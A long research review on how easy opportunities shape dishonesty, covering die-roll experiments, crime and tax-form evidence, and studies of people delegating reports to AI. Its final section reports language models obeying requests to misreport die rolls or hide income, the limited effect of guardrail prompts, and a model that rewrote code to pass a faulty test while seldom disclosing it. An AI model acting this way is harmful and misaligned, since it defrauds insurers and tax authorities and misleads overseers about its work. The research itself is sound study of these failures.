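If people turn down free money, lying must cost them something. A simple model puts the costs next to the gain:

value of a lie = money gained − moral cost − reputational cost

In this model, people lie when the money gained is greater than the moral cost, the reputational cost, and the time and trouble of lying combined. The moral cost is the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. The reputational cost covers the practical losses a person expects if others suspect the lie, such as a cancelled policy or a lost job.

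Suppose a false insurance claim is worth $100. Faking the receipt by hand would take an evening, which the claimant would pay $60 to avoid, and the reputational cost is $20. That leaves $20, so only people whose moral cost is below $20 will make the claim. If an image generator cuts the cost of faking the receipt from $60 to $5, that threshold rises to $75.

Suppose five claimants have moral costs of $5, $30, $60, $90 and $300. The $5 claimant was already cheating and switches to the generator. The $30 and $60 claimants would have been honest without it, but now they lie. The $90 and $300 claimants stay honest. The generator has given two of the five a new intention to deceive, although nobody's moral costs have changed.

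The number of people a tool leads to cheat in this way depends on how many have moral costs between the old limit and the new one. The average moral cost is a poor guide to this number. In this example, the average is $97, well above the new limit of $75. Making lies easier would change almost nothing in a population made up only of people who lie whenever they can and people who never lie. The partial liars in Zurich suggest that real populations contain many people between these extremes.

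Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested the effect of higher stakes by tripling the payoffs for 80 students and comparing them with 79 others who played for the usual sums. If many people had been just short of lying, the extra money should have led them to lie. Yet 33% of the high-stakes group claimed the maximum, compared with 39% of the others, a difference that could be chance. The test could have missed a moderate effect because the groups were so small, and Gerlach and colleagues concluded from their much larger pool that the size of the reward does matter.

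Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also suggest another explanation, that guilt may grow with the gain, so taking 15 francs dishonestly feels worse than taking five. Making a lie easier is different, because it saves the claimant an evening's work without taking any more from the insurer. Easier lying could therefore lead some people to cheat even if larger rewards had no effect.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also tested whether students were worried about what the experimenter would think. In one version, students took their winnings from an envelope of coins, then sealed it and dropped it into a box, so nobody could find out how much each had claimed. About 33% took all five francs, compared with 29% of students whose envelopes the experimenter could trace, and this difference could be chance too. In these experiments, at least, people seem to hold back mostly because of how they see themselves.

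Real claimants face some risk of detection. Protte and Mir Djawadi added possible checks and a substantial fine to a similar task. When participants knew how the checks worked, they exaggerated about equally whether a person or a machine did the checking. When they didn't know, they exaggerated more when a machine did it, and they tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum.

### Small lies and good excuses

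In Zurich, 27% of students claimed four francs, which is hard to explain by a simple dislike of lying. If all lies felt equally bad, a student who had decided to lie might as well claim five. If bigger lies felt worse, a student might be comfortable adding two francs but no more. She would claim four if she rolled a 2, but she would claim five if she rolled a 4. About as many students would move away from four as moved to it, and fours could not exceed one-sixth of all claims.

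Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi concluded that people were disguising their lies, since a claim of four looks more innocent than a claim of five. But the students with the sealed envelopes also claimed more fours than chance would produce, even though nobody could trace their claims, so they may have been disguising the lie from themselves.

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely had proposed much the same idea in 2008 under the name self-concept maintenance. In their theory, people cheat as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Small lies barely threaten that self-image, but the threat rises steeply once a lie becomes too big to excuse. The theory implies that ordinary people will do a lot of minor cheating and very little major cheating, and that making them think about honesty should reduce the minor kind.

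In a test of the last point, 229 students had four minutes to solve up to 20 matrices. Beforehand, half of them tried to recall the Ten Commandments and the other half tried to recall ten books they had read at school. Afterward, some students kept the page with their work, so they could claim any score, and the others handed it in. Among those who kept the page, the books group claimed to have solved 4.22 matrices on average and the Commandments group claimed 2.77. Students who handed it in had solved about three, whichever list they had tried to recall. Trying to recall the Commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

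A decade later, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with a plan fixed in advance, after consulting the original researchers. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) bases its main analysis on 4,674 students at 19 of the laboratories. Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more matrices than those who had recalled books, with a margin of error from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. In the original study, the Commandments group had claimed 1.45 fewer. Comparing laboratories, the researchers found no sign that religious students responded more strongly. The replication database FORRT lists no other attempt to repeat the study under *The Dishonesty of Honest People*.

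This is strong evidence that recalling the Ten Commandments does not make students more honest. It is weaker evidence against the theory as a whole, because students cheated so little that the reminder had little to reduce. Those who had recalled books claimed only 0.15 more matrices when they could cheat than when they could not. The die-roll experiments, which don't depend on reminders, also support the idea that people prefer small lies. But dishonesty research has had several allegations of fabricated data and several retractions in recent years, so large replications with a public plan deserve more trust than single striking results.

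Excuses are a more promising explanation for why some lies feel less wrong. In *Justified ethicality*, Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) also had people roll a die in private for money. Participants could roll three times, but only the first roll was meant to determine their pay, and the others were supposedly for checking the die. People who saw only one roll lied less. People also judged a lie less harshly when the false number had come up on one of the extra rolls.

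Someone who reports the best of three rolls never has to invent a number, but will report a six 42% of the time, compared with 17% for an honest person, and their average report will be almost five. The Zurich students also had this excuse, because Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let them roll again to make lying more comfortable. Some of the dishonesty they measured may therefore have depended on the extra rolls.

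An AI tool can supply similar excuses. A man who asks a chatbot what his stolen bicycle was worth, gets three estimates and enters the highest can tell himself that he didn't make the figure up. Bassarak and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the participants in *Justified ethicality* had both made the extra die rolls and seen the results, so either making or seeing them could have provided the excuse. The man with the bicycle has only seen the chatbot's estimates. If people need to have rolled the better number themselves, a chatbot's estimate may be a weaker excuse than a second roll.

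### With the opportunity and without it

Most of these experiments give every participant the same easy opportunity to lie, so they can show how many people are ready to take it, but not how many would have lied if lying had been harder. Some matrix experiments come closer to measuring this because they randomly assign participants to a group that can cheat or a group that can't.

In the original Ten Commandments study, students who had recalled books claimed to have solved 1.16 more matrices when they could cheat. The replication found a much smaller increase of 0.15, or about 5%, which could have been due to chance. Among students who had recalled the Commandments, the increase was 0.24, which was less likely to be due to chance.

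Part of the difference between the studies comes from scoring. The original study compared what students in the cheating group claimed to have solved with what students in the control group had verifiably solved. When Verschuere and colleagues did the same, the increase among students who had recalled books rose from 0.15 to 0.56. But some control students may have solved a matrix and forgotten to circle the numbers, which would lower their verified score and create a gap between the groups even if nobody cheated. Comparing claims in both groups avoids this problem, so the 0.15 figure is more reliable.

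The students had little reason to cheat, because only two participants, drawn at random, would receive $10 for each matrix they claimed to have solved. In the original group of 229, falsely claiming to have solved a matrix added about nine cents to a student's expected payment, which even slight moral discomfort would outweigh. The results therefore don't show that easy opportunities hardly matter.

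Joe and colleagues describe an experiment that let German students choose whether to have an opportunity to cheat. The students picked one of two die games. In the first, they rolled in front of the experimenter and won two euros if a certain number came up. In the second, they rolled in private and won one euro if they said that number had come up. An honest player should choose the first game, which pays twice as much for the same odds, but 47% chose the second. A few may have disliked being watched or misunderstood the rules. The others must have decided to lie before they rolled, so this experiment measures intention more directly than most die-roll experiments do.

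It also shows that people who intend to cheat look for opportunities to do so. If the same happens with AI tools, would-be cheats will be more common among users than non-users, even if the tools never changed anyone's intentions. Comparing the honesty of the two groups would then exaggerate the tools' influence.

People have to notice an easy opportunity to cheat before they can take it. Gerlach and colleagues point out that a sender–receiver game presents the lie as one of the options, while people rolling a die have to realise that they could misreport the roll. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found some evidence that not everyone does. They asked 60 people to guess what others had claimed in the die-roll task, and paid them for accuracy. Of the 41 who were new to the task, 12 guessed that every number would be equally common, as if nobody would lie. None of the 19 who had taken part before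 made that guess.

Another 111 students did the task twice, in separate sessions. The share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% in the first session to 77% in the second. Some may have thought of lying only after the first session, in which case scruples had little to do with their earlier honesty. Others may have considered lying the first time but held back until they were sure nobody would check.

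## What earlier changes in opportunity did to crime, tax cheating and everyday lies

Experiments with die rolls and coin tosses measure how many people will tell a small lie when it is easy, but not what happens when an entire country gains or loses an easy way to cheat and people have years to find out about it. Criminologists and economists have studied many such changes, from steering locks on cars to a new box on a tax form.

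### Opportunity as a cause of crime

For most of the twentieth century, criminologists mainly asked what made some people turn to crime, but in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson asked what allows a crime to happen. Their routine activity theory holds that most thefts and attacks require a likely offender to meet a suitable target with nobody around to protect it. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of would-be offenders stays the same.

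*Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) uses the theory to explain why burglary increased in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. More women had taken full-time jobs, which left more homes empty during the day, and electronic goods had become light enough to carry off. Felson and Clarke report that the weight of the smallest television on sale was the best predictor of a year's burglary rate.

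On this account, lighter televisions are a case of enablement, because the theory assumes that some people are already willing to steal. But Felson and Clarke, writing for the British Home Office, also made the stronger claim that opportunity is a "root cause" of crime. They argued that nobody can commit a crime without the physical opportunity, whereas many people from unhappy homes never commit one and many from comfortable homes do. This doesn't show that opportunity creates the intention to commit a crime, since a bank robber needs a bank but may have decided to steal long before choosing one.

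Their shoplifting example is more useful. A shop that makes stealing easy encourages more people to steal and helps each thief steal more. The new thieves have a new intention, while existing thieves who steal more have been enabled. The shop's losses alone won't show how many there are of each.

In *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?* (2012), Ronald Clarke claimed that easy opportunities, especially at work, can draw in people with no previous inclination to crime, though he acknowledged that the evidence for this and several related claims "needs to be strengthened". A Home Office discussion paper, as summarised by Professional Security, found that opportunity explains trends in the theft of particular items well, but that its role in the rise and fall of overall crime is less clear.

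### Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

Critics of Felson and Clarke's approach thought that opportunity determines only where and when a crime happens. In their view, a thief who can't open one car will try the next, so locking cars only moves the thefts elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement. If displacement were always complete, new tools for deception would only change how people deceive, since anyone set on deceiving would do so with or without them.

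Evidence from steering locks supports both sides. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older ones. When Germany required them on all cars, car theft fell immediately and stayed down.

Motorcycle helmet laws provide stronger evidence, because governments introduced them for safety reasons. A thief who rode off without a helmet now stood out. After Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding without one in 1980, motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 that year to 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts meanwhile rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts ended lower than they began. Anyone planning to steal a motorcycle could have brought a helmet, so the size of the fall suggests that seeing an unguarded motorcycle had given many thieves an intention to steal that they did not have before.

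The standard case against full displacement concerns suicide. Annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,298 in 1958 to 3,693 in 1975 as suppliers replaced poisonous domestic gas with a non-toxic kind, largely to save money. Some people in great distress did not switch to another method when one became unavailable. But this is evidence about whether people carry out an intention, and it doesn't show that the gas supply created the intention.

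Reviews of crime prevention mostly agree that displacement is partial. John Eck looked at 33 studies in 1993 and found little or none in 91% of them. Hesseling found none in 22 of 55 studies a year later, and in the other 33 the displaced crime never equalled the crime prevented. The largest of these counts, by Guerette and Bowers in 2009, covered 102 evaluations that had checked for displacement 572 times. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down their results:

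| What offenders might change | Times checked | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) |

The evaluations found displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27% they found the opposite, a drop in crime beyond the places or targets the measure protected. *Crime place policy and politics*, a 2024 overview of 17 systematic reviews, also concludes that measures aimed at particular places do not push much crime into nearby areas.

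CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a British review of research up to March 2021, found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies, a higher share than Guerette and Bowers found. Part of the difference comes from how each review counted. If a study looked for displacement in five ways and found it once, CREST counts one positive study, while Guerette and Bowers count one positive check out of five.

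The table's row on change of method is the most relevant to deception, because someone who swaps scissors and a photocopier for an image generator has changed only the method. Fewer than a tenth of the checks covered this. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that offenders may switch to hard-to-detect crimes, such as internet fraud, without evaluators noticing. The low rates of displacement are therefore less convincing for fraud than for street crime.

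People in London once cheated Underground ticket machines by wrapping a 10p coin in silver foil so that it passed for 50p. Felson and Clarke report that nearly 95,000 of these fakes turned up each month at the peak. After engineers modified the machines, fake pound coins began to appear, but fewer than 3,500 turned up each month, partly at stations where the foil trick had never been a problem. Most of the foil users seem to have given up, although officials thought they had moved on to this more serious fraud. They had been willing to cheat when any schoolboy could do it, but making a fake pound took equipment and metalworking skills they were not willing to learn. An AI tool that makes skilled forgery easy would put it within reach of such people again.

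### Children who vanished from American tax returns

Until 1987, Americans could claim a child or other dependent on their tax return by writing a first name. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had no easy way to check that the dependent existed, or that nobody else had claimed the same one. From the 1987 tax year, the IRS required the Social Security number of every dependent over the age of five.

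In *The Value of Honesty*, LaLumia and Sallee (2011) followed a sample of taxpayers from year to year through their returns. Of those who had claimed a dependent the year before, 20.3% claimed fewer in 1987, compared with an average of 14.0% in other years. The excess amounts to about 4.2 million dependents, or 5.5% of all those claimed in 1986. The IRS put the drop at about 7 million, worth $2.9 billion a year in tax, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *IRS Says US Taxpayers Invent Kids as Tax Dodge*. An IRS researcher thought that 80% of the missing children had probably never existed.

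There are innocent explanations for part of the drop, and LaLumia and Sallee tested the most likely one, that some parents had merely failed to get a number in time. Those parents should have claimed the child again a year or two later, but parents who lost a dependent in 1987 were no more likely to regain one than those who lost one in other years. The same tax reform also stopped working children from claiming an exemption for themselves while their parents claimed them. That would have led few families to drop a child, because the exemption was nearly always worth more to the parents. The IRS pursued the most extreme cases. According to Deseret News' *Where have all the dependents gone?* (1990), it identified 11,627 taxpayers who had dropped at least seven children in a single year, and had already closed 90% of these cases, with an average tax increase of $2,200.

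The old form made some lies possible that stopped when the form changed. It is harder to say whether it also created the intention to cheat. A man might already have wanted to cheat the IRS and invented a daughter because that was the simplest way. His case is enablement if he gave up cheating in 1987, and substitution if he exaggerated his gifts to charity instead. Another man might never have considered cheating until he noticed that the form would accept any name he wrote, so his intention would be new. A count of the children claimed would not distinguish these three cases.

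In the early years, the IRS ran computer checks on only 3% of the new numbers, so a false claim remained fairly safe. Yet the false claims disappeared and did not return for at least a decade. Taxpayers may have overestimated the checking, or they may have found it harder to excuse making up a nine-digit number than writing a name like "Emily". In either case, the box on the form affected what people decided to do, as well as what they could get away with.

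Most taxpayers apparently never used the loophole. The excess losses of dependents in 1987 correspond to about 2.5% of filers. Filers who lost no dependent that year would have saved an average of $275 by claiming one more in 1986, or about $550 in 2010 money. Fear of an audit can't explain much of this restraint. With a 2% chance of an audit and the usual penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, LaLumia and Sallee calculate that a moderately cautious taxpayer would have valued the chance to cheat at $268, almost the full $275. Those who cheated also had no more to gain than those who didn't. LaLumia and Sallee conclude that most people gave up money to be honest.

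That conclusion assumes that people had noticed the opportunity. Someone who never thought of inventing a child did not decide against taking the $275. Earlier IRS audits suggest that the idea took time to spread. The share of dependents claimed in error rose from 4.3% in 1965 to 11.2% in 1979, although a first name was enough to claim a dependent throughout that period. Other changes could have contributed, such as more divorced parents both claiming the same child. But if knowledge of the loophole was spreading, a count taken soon after a new opportunity appears will understate how many people eventually use it.

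Two similar rules had larger effects. When the IRS began asking parents to identify their babysitters in 1989, the number claiming the child care credit fell by 30%. In France, reported gifts to charity fell by 75% after the government required taxpayers to send in receipts, according to research that LaLumia and Sallee cite. Some of that drop no doubt came from honest donors who had lost their receipts. The French case is the most relevant to generative AI, because requiring receipts discourages false claims only while receipts are hard to fake.

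### Income that somebody else reports

Danish tax data seem to suggest the opposite, that people would cheat if they could. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

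Employers, banks and other third parties report most Danish income directly to the tax authority. An earlier version of the study, also called *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts evasion at 0.3% for this income and 37% for income that taxpayers report themselves. Total evasion is low because third parties report 95% of all income. The researchers attribute this to taxpayers' inability to cheat successfully rather than unwillingness to cheat.

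The tax authority randomly assigned audits and letters, but not who reported their own income, so the experiment did not create the gap between 0.3% and 37%. People who report their own income are often self-employed, and some may have chosen that work because cash is easy to hide, in which case they already intended to evade tax. Others may have become plumbers without thinking about tax and formed the intention when a customer first offered cash. The Danish comparison fits equally well with opportunity enabling existing intentions and with opportunity creating new ones.

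The Danish result also conflicts less with the American findings than it seems to. The Danish percentages are shares of income, while the American 2.5% is a share of people. If ten plumbers earn the same amount, 37% of their income goes unreported whether each hides 37% or four hide nearly everything and six hide nothing. Leaving out a cash payment is also probably easier to excuse than inventing a daughter. People in the die-roll experiments similarly preferred lies that stayed closer to the truth.

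Third-party reports would withstand AI forgery better than receipts. A taxpayer with an image generator can fake a receipt, but can't alter what an employer has already sent to the tax office. When an insurer, shop or tax office gets its information directly from someone with no reason to lie, better forgery tools should create few new intentions to deceive, because people will see that a forged document won't help them.

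### Taking means away and adding them

Felson and Clarke argue that if crime falls when an opportunity disappears, nobody can deny that crime rises when an opportunity appears. This is plausible for the total amount of crime, but it doesn't follow that more people intend to commit it. A forgery tool, for example, can change how many people manage to cheat an insurer without changing how many intend to. Clarke conceded in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the research on displacement shows that prevention works, not that opportunity causes crime.

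Even the total effects of removing and adding an opportunity may not be symmetrical, because removing one affects people who were already using it, while adding one affects only those who notice it. Prevention also tends to come with a warning. When a bus company in the north of England put cameras on five of its 80 double-deckers, vandalism by schoolchildren fell across the whole fleet, although three of the five cameras were dummies. The children were responding to what they believed about the buses. A new AI tool comes with no such warning, though people may hear rumours about how easily its fakes escape detection.

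Removing an easy method of cheating won't undo all the harm if the method has left people readier to cheat by other means. It can even create intentions to commit crime in other people. CREST describes how, after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks or supplying access cards. Smugglers presumably had less need of insiders before the change.

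There is less direct evidence about adding opportunities, because researchers can't reasonably give people chances to commit crimes like burglary. Felson and Clarke cite experiments with smaller temptations. In one, researchers left stamped, addressed letters in the street, and people were less likely to post the ones that contained money. Those who kept the money hadn't set out that day to steal from a letter, so they formed a new intention when they found it. In the 1920s, American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins, and only a few children resisted every time.

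Technology has sometimes added opportunities for fraud on a much larger scale. In the 1990s people learned to "clone" mobile phones, which put their calls on somebody else's bill. At its height in 1996, cloning cost American phone companies as much as $800 million a year. The companies then changed their systems and cloning ended, with no sign that cloners had switched to signing up under false names, the next most common phone fraud. Many cloners apparently would not have bothered with a more laborious deception. Some could have moved to frauds outside the phone business, which the phone companies would not have counted.

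### Lying by telephone, email and text

Telephones, email and messaging have given nearly everyone new ways to lie without facing the other person. In *Deception and Design* (2004), Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie asked students to record all their conversations and lies for seven days. The students lied most often on the telephone, least often in email, and at about the same rate in instant messages as face to face.

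Hancock and colleagues explained the pattern by three features of each medium: whether people talk in real time, whether the medium leaves a record, and whether the two people are in the same place. Real-time talk matters because many lies are unplanned answers to awkward questions. A record could expose a lie later, and people in the same place can see that some lies are false, such as a claim to be stuck in traffic. A telephone call happens in real time, usually leaves no record and keeps the speakers apart. Email also keeps them apart, but it leaves a record and gives the writer time to think.

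Email had the least lying of the media compared, even though it gives people time to compose a good story. This suggests that having a written record and fewer awkward moments discouraged lying more than the extra time encouraged it. AI chatbots resemble email because using one to invent an excuse takes a deliberate request and often leaves a log.

The diaries don't show whether the telephone created any intention to lie. A student who has already decided to get out of dinner may ring her friend because a call leaves no trace, which would be substitution. Or the friend may ring to ask why she missed the last dinner, and she may lie before thinking about it, though she would have answered an email honestly. To separate these cases, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a medium. The study also had only 28 participants, according to the University of Oregon's *Are people lying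 more with social media and smartphones?*, which describes communication researcher David Markowitz's attempt to repeat it.

Markowitz had 250 people keep the same kind of diary for a week, and added texting, social media and video chat. They lied most often, per conversation, on the phone and over video, as expected from the features of those media. But the differences between media were small, and differences between people accounted for more of the variation. People who lied a lot tended to have more antisocial personality traits, which fits the idea that people carry a readiness to deceive from one medium to another.

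The World Economic Forum (2021) republished Markowitz's account with the summary that lying is not significantly more prominent in the digital age. Two diary studies of different people, 17 years apart, are weak evidence for that. They also measure lies per conversation, so if smartphones led someone to have twice as many conversations, she could tell twice as many lies without any change in her measured rate.

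## What happens when people let a machine report for them

A person who lies by telephone or email has to say or write something false, but someone who delegates a task to another person or a machine may benefit from a lie without telling it themselves. For example, someone could tell an AI agent to claim back as much as possible on an expenses form, and then be reimbursed for a dinner that the agent made up.

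*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people become more willing to cheat when a machine reports for them. It describes 13 experiments, in four main studies, that used the die-roll task and a game about paying tax.

### Ten die rolls and a dial

In the first study, 597 Americans recruited online reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls on a screen, so the researchers could tell exactly who lied. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents, while a person who claimed ten sixes earned 60.

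The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. People in the first group typed in the numbers themselves. Those in the second wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". The third group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were accurate, sometimes too high or all sixes. The last group set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

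| How people reported | Participants | Honest | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed the numbers themselves | 152 | about 95% | 90–98% |
| Wrote rules for the machine | 142 | about 75% | 67–81% |
| Chose its training examples | 150 | about 50% | 43–60% |
| Set the dial | 153 | about 15% | 8–19% |

Anyone who set the dial short of "maximize accuracy" counted as cheating. Between a third and a half of these people turned it all the way to profit, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

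These machines were simple programs that the researchers had written, not AI models of the kind behind today's chatbots. The one behind the dial took the true rolls and changed numbers at random until they added up to a target between 35 and 60. What people asked of the programs therefore doesn't depend on how capable or well behaved any particular AI model is, and new models won't make the result out of date.

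The researchers expected rule-writers to be about as honest as people reporting for themselves, since a rule that turns ones into sixes is as plain a lie as typing a six in place of a one. Instead, the share who were honest was about 20 percentage points lower among rule-writers. Vagueness can't explain that drop, because the rules were explicit. Some people may feel less responsible for a false number when a machine enters it. Others may have thought of cheating only because they had to specify in a table what to report for a 1.

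### When people could choose whether to delegate

Outside an experiment, people usually decide for themselves whether to use a machine. The second study, with 801 participants, let everyone outside the control group choose between delegating the report and making it themselves. The researchers predicted that more people would delegate when the machine took vague instructions, but about half delegated under every interface. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as the people in the first study, who had no choice.

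Would-be cheats choosing the machine on purpose can explain only a little of the result. Of the 200 people offered the dial, 99 used it, and roughly 84 of those asked for some cheating. Even if everyone who declined the dial was honest, that is about 42% of the people offered it, compared with about 5% who cheated when they had no machine to use.

Oddly, vague interfaces attracted no more people than explicit ones, even though the dial let people cheat comfortably without giving up any money. In the German experiment with two die games, nearly half the students gave up a larger prize to play the game in which they could lie. Many of the people offered the dial seem to have had no plan to cheat until they were looking at it.

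### Putting the request into words

The 390 participants in the third study typed their instructions, as chatbot users usually do, instead of setting a dial. Each participant reported ten rolls themselves, wrote instructions for a human agent and wrote instructions for a chatbot, in random order. Afterwards they stated which number they had wanted the agent to report for each roll, so the researchers could compare their intentions with their instructions.

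By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, and more than half of those asked for all sixes. OpenAI's GPT-4 classed 26% of the same instructions as dishonest. Independent human readers classed 40% as dishonest, mainly because they saw more requests for a little cheating. Some instructions were hard to classify. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

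The 25% rate matches the rule-writers' and is far below the dial's 85%, even though free text leaves plenty of room for hints. One reason may be that participants had to explain how to report a die roll, and there are few ways to do that without either asking for the truth or plainly asking for something else. A customer who tells an agent to "get me the biggest refund you can" is giving it a goal, which is closer to setting the dial. The rate for ordinary requests to AI agents could therefore be well above 25%.

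Participants asked chatbots to cheat about as often as they asked people. The fourth study repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their earnings. The researchers took 35% of whatever they declared and gave it to the Red Cross. This time, people wanted the chatbot to declare slightly less than the human agent, on average 82.9% of their income compared with 85.0%. Neither GPT-4 nor the independent readers detected this difference in the instructions. Köbis and colleagues rightly point out that even two percentage points would matter to a tax authority, but the figure comes from the 695 people left after the researchers removed 257 others for unusable instructions. Most of those removed had misunderstood the task, for example by asking the agent to change the tax rate.

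### How often the agent goes along with it

A dishonest instruction produces a lie only if the agent follows it. The researchers passed the die-roll instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who earned five cents for every report that matched what the person giving the instructions wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, people still fully complied with only 42% of the requests for all sixes, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. The gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for chatbots and GPT-4 those meant for people.

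In about 14 of every 100 instructions, people asked for all sixes. Given these instructions, human agents would have told about six complete lies and GPT-4 about 13. The people giving the instructions had the same intentions in both cases, so the seven additional lies come from GPT-4 carrying out those intentions more often than human agents would.

The tax game gave a less simple picture. Köbis and colleagues report what the agents did with each kind of request:

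| What the principal wanted | Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Human | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Honesty | Machine | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Some cheating | Human | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Some cheating | Machine | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Declare nothing | Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Declare nothing | Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

When principals wanted to hide all their income, human and machine agents each declared the full amount in 35% of cases. In the other 65%, the machine nearly always declared nothing, as the principal wished, while people more often declared part of the income. Some may have been softening an order they disliked, and others may have misjudged what the principal wanted. These tax results fit the usual summary, that people refuse and machines obey, less well than the die-roll results do.

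### Guardrails, and the models released since

The researchers also tried to stop the models from complying by adding guardrails, which are instructions or training measures meant to prevent a model from doing something. They wrote three messages. The mildest reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. The next stated that reporting the die roll inaccurately is a form of dishonesty. The strongest was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They tested each message both in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, and at the end of the principal's request, making six guardrails in all.

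With no guardrail, GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of requests for all sixes, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. Each of the six guardrails made GPT-4, the oldest of the four, report honestly in most cases. The three newer models still complied with most requests under every guardrail except the ban at the end of the principal's request. In the tax game, where compliance was already lower, all three messages worked fairly well when placed at the end of the request, except on Llama. The system-prompt reminder that misreporting income is dishonest had no clear effect.

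The guardrail that worked best, a sentence forbidding cheating on the specific task, is also the least practical. Nobody who wants a machine to cheat will add that sentence. A company could add it automatically, as the researchers did, but it would first have to know what the user was reporting, such as die rolls, income or the contents of a stolen suitcase, and write a ban for each.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and no one seems to have published a test of the same requests on 2026 models. The closest evidence is about models that cheat on their own initiative. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that could not be completed honestly because they included a contradictory test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in none of 240 attempts and nearly always pointed out the faulty test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120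 attempts by rewriting its solution to pass the faulty test, and it clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of those cases. Yet when the researchers had earlier asked it what it would do in 200 written dilemmas, it never chose the shortcut.

Current models differ a great deal, and their answers about cheating don't reliably predict their behavior. A model that won't cheat to finish its own task might still report a false number because a user asked it to. It would be rash to treat the 93% figure as a description of current AI, or to assume that the problem has gone away.

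### Why a vague goal makes cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues explain the dial's effect by suggesting that it reduces people's discomfort about lying. Someone who types a 6 beneath a picture of a 1 can hardly avoid noticing the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit has stated a goal that sounds respectable and the program works out which numbers to falsify. Because people could gain at most 25 cents, even slight discomfort would keep most of them honest, and a small reduction in it could change their minds.

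The explanation draws on three older ideas. In 2007, the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang described "moral wiggle room", the freedom to act selfishly that uncertainty gives people. Their participants could find out for free whether taking more money would hurt somebody else, and many chose not to. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, describe the same process as self-justification made possible by ambiguity. Neeru Paharia and colleagues studied indirect agency, in which a person does harm through somebody else and is blamed less for it. Albert Bandura's moral disengagement is a broader term for the ways people avoid applying their own standards to what they do, such as giving it a harmless name or treating it as someone else's responsibility.

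These ideas suggest different remedies. If people cheat because they can avoid knowing what the machine will do, showing them what it will do should make them more honest. If a harmless-sounding name helps them cheat, the name should change.

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested both remedies on 788 people, all of whom had to use a dial. Half were shown a table of the false numbers the program would report at each position, which they could explore for as long as they liked before deciding. Separately, half saw the original labels and half saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

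The table made no significant difference to the settings people chose. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.28 with it and 4.09 without it. People who had the table tried out more than twice as many settings and then predicted their payments more accurately, so they had not ignored it. The labels mattered much more. Calling the far end "cheating" lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56, raised the share choosing full honesty from 11% to 30%, and lowered the share choosing the maximum from 31% to 20%.

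So the name of the option did more to encourage cheating than ignorance of its effects, which fits Bandura's account better than moral wiggle room in its original sense. The result also counts against the idea that the dial works mainly by bringing cheating to mind, because fewer people cheated when the label said "cheating" than when it said "profit". But the blunt labels removed less than a third of the dishonest gain. An honest participant earned a bonus of 35 pence, while people averaged 51 pence with the original labels and 46 with the blunt ones.

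### Whether the dial creates a new intention

Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, believes that AI can lead people to ask for things they would not do themselves, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In this report's terms, that is a new intention to deceive. The first study supports this more directly than any of the research on crime or taxes. Participants were randomly assigned to use the dial or type in their own numbers, so the dial users were no more dishonest to begin with. The dial also did not make lying easier, since typing a false number takes no more effort. If about 5% of the people who typed their own numbers cheated and 85% of the dial users did, most of the dial users apparently made a decision they would not have made without it.

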